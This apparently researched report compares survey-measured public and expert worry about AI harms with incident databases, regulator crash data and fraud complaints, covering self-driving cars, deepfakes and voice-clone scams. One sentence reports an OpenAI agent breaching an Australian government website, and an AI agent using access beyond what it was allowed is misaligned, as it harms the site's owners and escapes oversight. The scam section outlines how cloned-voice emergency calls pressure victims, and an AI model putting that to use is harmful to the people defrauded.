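# Public fears about AI harms compared with recorded incidents

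## What is being compared: worry, incidents and harm

Evidence of public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) and evidence of harm from AI come from different sources. Polling organisations ask samples of adults, and occasionally of AI researchers, what worries them. Road-safety regulators, fraud-complaint centres, statistical offices and volunteers who keep lists of AI mishaps record some of what has gone wrong. People often worry a great deal about harms with few recorded cases and rather little about others with many. Such a gap can mean that the public is misinformed, as commentators are quick to conclude, but it can also arise because incidents are badly counted or because the survey asked about something the count does not cover.

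The seven harms compared here range from self-driving car crashes, which regulators can count, to catastrophes that nobody can count because they have not happened. Fraudsters telephone people with a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, appear in election campaigns and as fake sexual images of real people. Employers may replace workers with software. Some people have killed themselves or become delusional after long conversations with chatbots. Some researchers fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, or that AI will help someone carry out an attack with mass casualties.

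In this report, worry means the concern people express in surveys, not how likely they think a harm is. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Harm that goes unrecorded, for example because the victim never learns that the voice on the phone was synthetic, does not count as an incident. An incident database is a public collection of AI incidents, which its editors gather mostly from news reports. A mismatch is a gap, in either direction, between the level or ranking of worry and the recorded harm.

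### How harm turns into a count

Exposure is how much people use a system, in whatever unit suits it: miles driven, users, telephone calls. Write E for exposure, H for the number of harms that occur and N for the number that somebody records. Then N = E × (H/E) × (N/H), since E and H cancel. In words:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

This is an identity, true by definition, and no data could refute it. Its use is to separate three things that a single count runs together. The reporting rate is the share of harms that people recognise as involving AI and then record, so it has two parts of its own. If half the victims of some fraud realise that AI was involved, and one in ten of those complains to a body that keeps records, the reporting rate is 5%. (Cases in which somebody blamed AI wrongly have to come out of the count first.)

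Suppose people use a system 100 million times in a year, the system harms someone once in every million uses, and one harm in ten reaches a database. That makes 100 harms and 10 recorded incidents. The next year, use doubles to 200 million and the risk per use stays the same, but journalists have taken an interest and one harm in five now reaches the database. That makes 200 harms and 40 recorded incidents, four times as many incidents as the year before.

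Total harm doubled in this example, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on the problem. The incident rate, which is incidents divided by exposure, also doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2 per million uses, but only because reporting improved. Dividing by exposure therefore corrects for growth in use but not for changes in reporting. If the reporting rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, then 40 incidents could represent anywhere from 200 to 2,000 harms.

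Incident counts also need to be compared with a base rate, which is how often an outcome happens without the AI system. Human drivers crash, phone scams existed long before voice cloning, and firms have always laid people off. Only the excess over the base rate can be attributed to the AI. A system can be involved in many incidents and still reduce total harm if what it replaces caused more.

The reporting rate is usually the hardest of the three terms to determine. When a database relies on news reports, the rate depends on what editors choose to print. Psychologists measured those choices for another kind of harm half a century ago.

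### Does fear follow frequency?

Causes of death suit the question well because official statistics come close to the true frequencies. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) drew up a list of 41 causes, from smallpox (no deaths) to all diseases together. In their first experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they chose the more likely cause of death and estimated how many times more likely it was. The instructions explained that "more likely" referred to people in the United States in general, not to the person answering.

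People could usually pick the more common of two causes of death when it was at least twice as common as the other, but some of their errors were very large. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke, and on average the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people. They also ranked tornadoes above asthma as a cause of death, though asthma killed about twenty times as many people.

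In another experiment, 74 students, four of whom the researchers later excluded, estimated yearly deaths from each cause after learning the true figure for one of them. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Students who were given the figure for road deaths estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year and heart disease about 26,000, when the true figures were about 2 and 738,000. Among causes of similar frequency, estimates were relatively high for floods, tornadoes, accidents and cancer, and relatively low for diabetes, asthma, tuberculosis and heart disease. Thirty students who were told about these biases and urged to resist them did no better than earlier students who had received no warning.

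On a logarithmic scale, the average estimates correlated with the true frequencies at about 0.9. Lichtenstein and colleagues were rightly unimpressed, since the true frequencies differed by a factor of more than 800,000, and anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will score well over that range.

The researchers suspected that newspaper coverage skewed people's estimates of how often different causes kill. They read the local daily in Eugene, Oregon, for 184 days of 1975 and counted the deaths it reported. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. These counts can serve as a proxy for reporting rates. The paper reported 36 tornado deaths, perhaps every one in the country on those days, and 49 deaths from heart disease, roughly one in 7,600 of those nationwide. A database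 of fatal incidents compiled from that newspaper would have made tornadoes and heart disease look about equally deadly.

Combs and Slovic's *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979) compared the number and length of articles on each cause with the number of people it killed, and found a similar bias. As quoted in *Charting Death*, they found that homicide received about three times as many articles as all diseases together, and that the articles were more than twice as long. By the rates Lichtenstein and colleagues used, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide, so each homicide drew about 280 times as many articles as each death from disease.

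The pattern has not faded. Our World in Data, a research publisher, compared American deaths in 2023 with article counts for three outlets, which FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) lists as the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. In a chart on Voronoi, a website for data graphics, homicide's share of New York Times coverage is 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's is over 18,000 times.

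The evidence that the news exaggerates dramatic dangers is much stronger than the evidence that the public believes the exaggeration, though many textbooks combine the two into one story. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data and later studies in Germany and Switzerland that had used the same causes of death. Pachur ranked 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic causes by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates, then compared the ranks. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the 1978 data. With the three datasets combined, the results were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did.

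The number of cases that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. People apparently discount what they read, at least when asked to estimate a frequency. If they judge AI harms the same way, harms that victims talk about at home will seem more common than harms they hide out of shame, regardless of press coverage.

Pachur's result concerns estimates of frequency, and Pachur allows that coverage may still shape how risky a thing feels. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed a decade of studies of that feeling, in which people rated dozens of hazards for riskiness and for qualities such as newness and controllability. The ratings of those qualities varied mainly along two dimensions, which Slovic called "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread risk if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many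 at once, or if some bear the danger while others take the benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Lay people rated a hazard as riskier the more dread it inspired, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year.

League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet in earlier work with the same activities, Slovic and colleagues had found that both lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year. They feared what it might do in a disaster, and records of ordinary years are a poor guide to that. Slovic concluded that lay people use a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes considerations experts leave out, and that there is sense in it as well as error.

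If worry about AI depends on how dreadful and new the risks seem, it will differ from a count of past incidents even when everyone has the count right. Whether that worry is reasonable depends on how bad an extraordinary event could be and how likely it is, and the incident record contains neither number.

### What the public and AI experts told Pew

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the public and people who work on AI about the same list of AI harms, which makes its survey the best starting point for comparing the two groups. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults between 12 and 18 August 2024, drawn from a panel it recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 experts between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The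 answers are therefore more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

Pew drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. It found e-mail addresses for those who lived in the United States and kept the people who confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered research, business, policy and ethics, so the sample includes both people who build AI and people who study its effects. Most of them may have no special knowledge of fraud or the labour market. No census of AI experts exists to weight the answers against, so Pew treats them as the views of only those who replied.

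Respondents all saw the same seven items in random order, under the question "how concerned are you about...", and chose one of five answers from "extremely" to "not at all". The table gives the shares who chose "extremely" or "very".

| Concern | US adults | AI experts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% | +13 |
| People's personal information being misused by AI | 70% | 59% | +11 |
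| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | +6 |
| AI leading to less connection between people | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% | +31 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The popular picture of a frightened public and relaxed experts fits two of the seven concerns, job loss and human connection. The two groups are equally worried about bias, and experts are slightly more worried about inaccurate information, though the four-point difference is only just larger than the sampling error. Job loss gets a lot of attention, but it ranks sixth among the public's concerns and last among the experts'.

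Because Pew could not weight the expert sample, its make-up affects the averages. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a good effect on the country over twenty years, so a sample with more women would have been less optimistic overall. The big gap on jobs would probably remain, because McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that male and female experts felt much the same about job loss.

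These figures cannot show whether experts or the public are right. Experts may worry less about jobs because they know the limits of the technology, or because their own jobs seem safe. The public may worry more because it has seen earlier waves of automation more closely. Further progress on the question requires labour statistics, which have their own difficulties.

### Worry and expected probability

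Pew's question doesn't define "concerned." People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most buyers of fire insurance are, or unconcerned about something they think is certain. A German study measured concern and perceived likelihood separately.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each respondent rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

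Across the 71 statements, the public's average ratings of likelihood and risk had a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the experts, the correlation was 0.04. Neither differs reliably from zero, although 71 statements are too few to rule out a modest link in the public's answers. How risky people thought a development was gave almost no indication of whether they expected it.

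| "In 10 years, AI..." | Public: likely | Public: risky | Experts: likely | Experts: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | +91 | +78 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | +57 | +46 |
| determines warfare | +24 | +66 | +40 | +72 |
| independently drives automobiles | +69 | +36 | +60 | −11 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −76 | +31 |

Criminal misuse scored high on every measure. The public rated self-driving cars about as likely as criminal misuse but only half as risky. The public thought the destruction of humanity rather unlikely and the experts thought it extremely unlikely, yet both groups placed its risk above the midpoint. That risk rating still looks oddly low, because it is lower than the one for criminal misuse. Possibly some people took "risky" to mean "bad if it happened" while others factored in the small chance of its happening. The study does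 not show which reading respondents used. Respondents typically finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as affective, meaning gut feelings about each statement.

The row on jobs differs from Pew's findings. In Germany, experts thought large job losses slightly more likely than the public did and rated them about equally risky. In the United States, Pew found that experts were less than half as likely as the public to be highly concerned. The samples differ in country and recruitment, which may explain some of this, but the questions also differ. Brauner and colleagues asked people to rate a stated outcome, the destruction of many jobs. Pew asked how concerned people were about AI "leading to job loss" and left them to judge how much loss there would be. An expert who expected only a little could answer "not too concerned" to Pew and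 still agree that losing many jobs would be serious.

### What the wording does to the answers

Several pairs of questions in the Pew survey show how much people's answers depend on what they are asked. Pew asked both whether people were concerned about job loss and whether they expected it. Over the next twenty years, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs. Both figures are higher than the shares who were highly concerned, so some people in each group must expect fewer jobs without being highly concerned. Pew also asked about particular occupations, and for one of them, truck drivers, the experts were more pessimistic than the public, with 62% expecting fewer jobs against 33%.

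The number of people counted as worried also depends on where an analyst draws the line, just as the number of recorded incidents depends on an editor's choices. If "somewhat concerned" counts as worried, 86% of the public and 60% of the experts worry about job loss, and a journalist could report that most experts share the public's fear.

A single number in a question can change people's answers. In the experiment on yearly deaths, one group of students was told that 50,000 people died in road accidents, and the other that 1,000 died by electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but the students who saw the larger one gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. A poll that opens by mentioning millions of lost jobs or a famous scam may have a similar effect.

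A fixed list of concerns also limits what a survey can show. Pew's seven items include job loss and impersonation. The impersonation item covers voice-clone scams, election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes without distinguishing them, so the 78% in the table cannot be divided among the three. No item mentions car crashes, chatbots and suicide, or loss of control. Someone who feared only loss of control could not record it on that list, so ranking that fear below the seven would be a mistake. Pew did ask elsewhere how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans in the next twenty years, and 35% of the public and 20% of the experts answered "extremely" or "very". Those answers cannot go into the same ranking because the question was about probability, not concern.

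Survey questions also differ in whom the harm would affect. Pew found that 43% of American adults thought AI was more likely to harm them personally than to benefit them, while 34% thought its effect on the country would be negative. Only the question about the country offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, which a third of people chose. That difference in options may be the only reason Americans appear to fear more for themselves than for the country.

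In a cleaner test, Brauner and colleagues asked people to rate, for every statement, the risk to "you personally" and to society. The two ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers dropped the one for society from their analysis. This shows that people order the statements in nearly the same way under either question. The levels could still differ, because the correlation would be perfect even if someone rated every development as worse for society than for themselves by the same amount.

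Survey answers about worry for society should be compared with total harm, which is exposure multiplied by harm per unit of exposure, summed over everyone. Answers about worry for oneself should be compared with the respondent's own risk, which is their own exposure multiplied by the same harm per unit. Someone who never uses a chatbot can reasonably have no fear of chatbots for themselves and still worry a good deal about other people.

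## Self-driving cars, and a test of AI incident databases

For most AI harms, the closest thing to a count is an incident database built from news reports. Self-driving cars are the exception among the seven harms, because American regulators require companies to report crashes, and California also requires them to report the miles they drive in tests. Researchers can therefore compare fear of these cars with a crash rate and find out how much a news-based database misses.

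### How three databases collect their cases

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database through its website. Editors review each submission and file reports of the same event under one incident number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025, and found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had sent in a single report. The most prolific were current or former editors, so the contents depend a good deal on what a few people looked for.

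The AI Incident Database editors define an incident in their guide as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. They do not rule on whether every claim is true. They record harms that have not yet happened separately, as "issues", a category Lam (2022) proposed after such cases had piled up in the review queue. One incident can also cover many harms. Incident 1585, for example, covers more than 8,000 users of the chat service Discord whom its automated moderation reportedly banned over harmless images.

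The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software to select entries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the cluster gets the most common label.

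To merge duplicates, the OECD's software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same event. Articles are added to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to mistake later ones for a separate event. This affects stories that return to the news when a court or minister acts. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website in June 2026, and the monitor has an entry for that breach dated 10 November, when the prime minister announced a regulator.

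The hazard category is very wide and includes news about AI that doesn't describe accidents. Recent entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

The third collection, AIAAIC (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. As its name suggests, it also covers controversies and software that is not AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. They combined AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database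 because people review the entries in both. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automated and they considered it too broad.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects cases | Submitters and editors | Language models | Submitters and reviewers |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | A sudden public event, including controversies |
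| Latest figure | Highest incident number 1828, mid-November 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, mid-November 2026 | 1,478 entries in a 2026 study |

These three figures measure different quantities, and adding them together could count the same event more than once. The 1828 is a serial number from the front page of the AI Incident Database, and may differ from the number of live entries. The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries available to Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) for *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which elsewhere reports that the repository's harm categories draw on more than 2,000 incidents.

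The pace of additions is no better a guide. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, publishes a summary every three months. The editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), 108 in the following three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), and 148 from May to July 2026. Part of that rise came from Kosovo. After reading about AI-generated videos around the country's election, Atherton searched back through the local press for cases that the foreign press had ignored (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The same batch included a cluster of self-driving vehicle incidents, and Atherton warns readers not to take either cluster as a measure of how often such harms happen.

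The press rarely repeats that warning. In TIME magazine, Booth (2026) reported that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, under the heading of AI's growing potential to cause harm. By the identity for recorded incidents, wider use of AI or more active reporting could produce the same rise. The yearly totals also change, because the database's editors keep adding cases to past years, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

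Li and colleagues point out that a database of single events will miss harms that build up gradually, such as the devaluation of artists' work. A car crash has a date and a place, so it should be the kind of harm these databases record best.

### Fear of self-driving cars and their crash record

The AAA, an American motoring organisation, surveys drivers every year about self-driving vehicles. In early 2025, 61% said they were afraid to ride in one and 13% said they would trust one, compared with 66% and 9% a year earlier. The question is about riding in the car, so it measures respondents' worry for themselves, and most of them had never had the chance to ride in one. The German public surveyed by Brauner and colleagues also rated self-driving cars as fairly risky, though the academics surveyed did not.

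The best-documented service is Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of such vehicles since 2021. In 2024, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison of 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The rates for police-reported crashes were 2.1 and 4.68.

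The injury figure for Waymo was based on only about four crashes. A second paper by Kusano and colleagues, published in 2025, extended the record to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, and it was not significantly worse in any category.

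Whether this shows that the cars are safer depends mostly on the human benchmark. A national average is a poor benchmark because it includes motorway driving, which produces fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Kusano and colleagues therefore matched their benchmark to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. Reporting is also uneven, since companies must report even small knocks while human drivers often settle them without calling the police. This makes robotaxis look worse in a comparison of all crashes, which is a reason to prefer comparing injuries and airbag deployments. However, a benchmark of all human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a robotaxi that beats it is not necessarily safer than a careful driver.

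The types of road that Waymo's cars use change as the service grows. Atherton's list of incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 includes one in which Waymo cars reportedly entered closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California that April. The surface-street results are little evidence of how the cars perform on freeways.

Waymo's authorship of these papers is a reason for some caution, though less than critics usually suggest. Its employees chose the method, and the company supplied the mileage, which outsiders largely have to take on trust. The crash counts come from federal reports that anyone can download, and Waymo would have to break a reporting order to hide an injury crash. If its cars had no real advantage on injury crashes, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage almost fivefold to produce the measured 80% advantage, though a smaller bias is quite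 possible. The result applies only to Waymo, not to other companies' cars.

Deaths are too rare to show much about whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. At that rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would lead to 0.7 deaths on average, with about an even chance of none. A fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below average. The death that most shaped the industry came much earlier, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

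A crash rate also leaves out some things people may reasonably dislike. Atherton's list includes a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, one that entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix with a passenger aboard, and one that floodwater swept off a road in San Antonio. None of these would necessarily count as an injury crash. Still, if the 61% were afraid of being hurt, the evidence from Waymo suggests that they would be more at risk in an ordinary taxi. Slovic's work on dread offers a plausible reason for this gap between fear and risk, since a passenger in a driverless car has given up control to something new and hard to inspect.

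### The database against California's collision reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this could have been learned from the AI Incident Database alone. The largely negative result came from a group that included Sean McGregor, who started the database. The paper describes how a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model" and how, four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding fraud on an industrial scale.

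Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from infectious disease surveillance. Health agencies in the pandemic could not count every case, but they could often tell whether an outbreak was growing or settling down. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for an AI harm, from no evidence of any case, through rapid expansion, to a steady ("endemic") level and finally to rare cases under control. They then asked whether the database would put self-driving cars in the same phase as a better source did.

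That source was the California Department of Motor Vehicles, to which companies testing autonomous vehicles must report every collision within ten days. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57% of those months. The state had 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 incidents had been collisions in California, the database would have held fewer than one in ten of the state's cases. The true share must be lower, because some of the 75 happened elsewhere or were not collisions.

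Even if the press covered only one collision in twenty, the two series would still rise and fall together as long as that share stayed steady. Abraham and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.123 between them, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. At that level, a straight-line relation with one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which still accounts for only 4% of the variation, and no shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation.

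For the comparison of phases, they classified each month in each series by two things, namely how far the count stood from that series' own average and whether it was rising. The two series landed in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some agreement will happen by luck, as two people who both guess "dry" on most days will often agree about the weather without looking outside. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance. Given how often each phase came up in each series, luck alone would have produced 9.7% agreement, so

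kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value was partly unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months fall in the "no evidence" phase, and the state's data put no month in that phase. Agreement was therefore possible in only 39 months, which caps kappa at about 0.40. The empty months are a fair criticism of the database, but kappa cannot show whether it did reasonably well in the other 39.

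Abraham and colleagues say the shared period runs from January 2019 to February 2025 and lasts 85 months, but those dates span 74 months. The percentages they report fit 85, so either the dates or the number of rows in the data must be wrong. The conclusion about correlation holds either way. To be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, r would have to exceed about 0.21 with 85 months and about 0.23 with 74. Kappa might change somewhat if eleven months were removed.

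The database's clearest failure involved Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company suspended its service. The state's data show six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the suspension and almost none afterward. But the average number of self-driving incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months, because the press was writing about Cruise. A reader who knew only the database could have concluded that taking the cars off the road had made things worse.

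The two sources disagree partly because they cover different things. The state's reports concern autonomous test vehicles in California. The 75 incidents include Tesla cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, an allegation about Tesla's marketing, and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Abraham and colleagues excluded the Teslas when they interpreted the record by hand, but not from the statistical comparison. A fairer test would have compared only Californian collisions from both sources. It might well have found a stronger correlation, though the empty months would have remained empty.

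### The falling rate per mile

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage reports to calculate incident rates for December 2020 to November 2024. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, and the database had 39 incidents for the period, or 1.67 per million miles. A straight line fitted to the monthly rates fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, with a p-value of 0.274. If the true rate had been constant, random variation would still have produced a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a trend real.

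Abraham and colleagues nevertheless take the decline to suggest that growth in driving, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that but do not establish it. Over four years, a slope of that size amounts to a fall of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, which is large relative to the average of 1.67. The p-value therefore reflects the small number of incidents and is not evidence that the rate stayed constant. But the incident counts come from news reports, so a falling rate could equally mean that editors had lost interest in minor robotaxi mishaps.

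They also compare 1.67 with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers and call the two comparable, though they urge caution. That caution deserves more emphasis than the comparison, because the 39 incidents include near misses and events outside California, while the miles are from California only, and the database leaves out most collisions. The mileage comes from reports on testing, so it may omit miles that companies drove in commercial service. These errors bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. Whatever its faults, Kusano's comparison counts the same kind of crash for self-driving cars and human drivers.

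After the statistics failed, the researchers relied on their own judgment. They read the database's entries and picked out the events that changed how much autonomous driving there was in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit after October 2023. They conclude that informed people can use the database to say which phase a harm has reached. This part of the paper is weaker than the rest. The researchers already knew the history, and they assumed at the outset that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so they had to attribute any rise in incidents to more driving.

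### Deepfakes, where there is nothing to check against

Abraham and colleagues then applied the same method to deepfakes, which no regulator counts. The database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. In place of miles driven, they used stars on GitHub, the website where programmers share code and star projects they like. They added up the stars for eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and treated the total as the amount of deepfake software in circulation. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention.

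The researchers used a regression to predict each month's incidents from the stars, the searches and a smooth trend over time, and treated whatever it left unexplained as "excess risk". An algorithm that looked for shifts in the average of this series found the main one in March 2022. For the next 43 months the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, and Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic and remained uncontrolled.

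The paper attributes the March 2022 break to the release of two easy face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, more than a year after the break, so they cannot explain it, though something else may have changed in March 2022. The paper's own appendix credits Roop with setting off a "2023 viral explosion", which fits the raw counts, since incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged the year after.

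The date of the break changed when the researchers varied how fast stars lose their weight. It moved to February 2022 for half-lives of 6 and 12 months. With a half-life of 24 months, the value used in the main analysis, this check put it in September 2021. The researchers consider the result robust because every version has a quiet period followed by a busy one. That pattern is believable, but it is already visible in the raw counts. The adjusted series was supposed to add the timing, which varies with the half-life.

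Before the break, the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. Most months had none, so a measure that takes the logarithm of the count has to substitute some small number for zero. Two of the paper's significant results on policy come from those years. Excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, which the researchers offer as evidence that platforms can suppress deepfakes. It rose by 1.77 after Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019, which they attribute to people looking harder. Each comparison used the three months before and the three months after, and one or two incidents would be typical for that whole period, which is too few to support a conclusion about policy.

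When set to allow more breaks in the same series, the algorithm put the big jump in January 2023 and found another shift in early 2025. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any segment, but the excess was back near its long-run average because GitHub stars had multiplied too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per tool fell or the number of stars just grew faster than the number of incidents. Star counts are unlikely to settle this, because someone who pays a website to clone a voice has no reason to visit GitHub.

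## Voice-clone scams and other AI fraud

Fraud leaves a better record than most deepfakes because some victims complain to a government agency and state how much they lost. Since 2025 the FBI has also marked the complaints that mention AI. Those complaints make it possible to compare the AI fraud people hear about most, a phone call in the cloned voice of a relative, with the kinds that take the most money.

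### How a family emergency call works

The caller needs a recording of the relative, perhaps from a video on social media or a voicemail greeting. Cloning software turns the recording into a list of numbers that captures the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch, timbre and accent. A speech generator then uses those numbers to read out whatever the caller types. Early systems needed hours of recordings, but current ones need only seconds. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried six cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission.

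The clone rarely has to sustain a conversation. The victim hears a few seconds of crying and a plea for help, and then a supposed lawyer, police officer or kidnapper takes over the call. This person supplies a reason to hurry and a reason to tell nobody, and asks for money in a form that is hard to recover. Older Americans who reported losing money to someone posing as a relative or friend had most often paid with gift cards, according to the FTC (2025). (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency.)

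Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, described one of these calls to a Senate committee in June 2023. She heard sobbing that she took to be her 15-year-old daughter's, and then a man said he had kidnapped the girl. He demanded $1 million and later lowered the demand to $50,000. The daughter was safe on a skiing trip, and DeStefano paid nothing.

The evidence that someone had cloned the daughter's voice was her mother's certainty that she recognised it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fraudsters were making tearful calls to grandparents long before they could clone voices, and a frightened listener on a bad line can imagine the resemblance. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre recorded losses to emergency scams of C$2.4 million in 2021 and C$9.2 million in 2022, before ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, opened its service to the public in January 2023. Some calls that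 do use a cloned voice would have succeeded without it.

### Who fears these calls, and who reports having had one

AI impersonation topped Pew's list of concerns, but Pew did not ask about phone calls in particular. In 2023, Gallup asked Americans how often they worried about various crimes. About 57% worried frequently or occasionally about being tricked by a scammer into sending money or giving access to a bank account. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) notes that this worry ranked second, behind identity theft. Gallup's question did not mention AI, so it measured fear of scams in general.

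Most surveys that ask about cloned voices come from companies with something to sell. McAfee, which makes security software, surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries in 2023 and announced that a quarter had some experience of an AI voice scam. That quarter was made up of 10% who said it had happened to them and 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew. One call can lead several people to give the second answer, because people tell their friends about frightening calls.

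McAfee also reported that 77% of the victims had lost money. If the 10% and the 77% held in the United States, about 26 million adults would have received such a call and 20 million would have lost money. In Gallup's poll the same year, 8% of American adults, or about 21 million, said they had fallen victim to a scam of any kind in the previous twelve months. McAfee's question had no time limit, but cheap cloning services had been on the market for only a few months. Voice-clone scams cannot plausibly have had nearly as many victims in that time as all scams had in a year.

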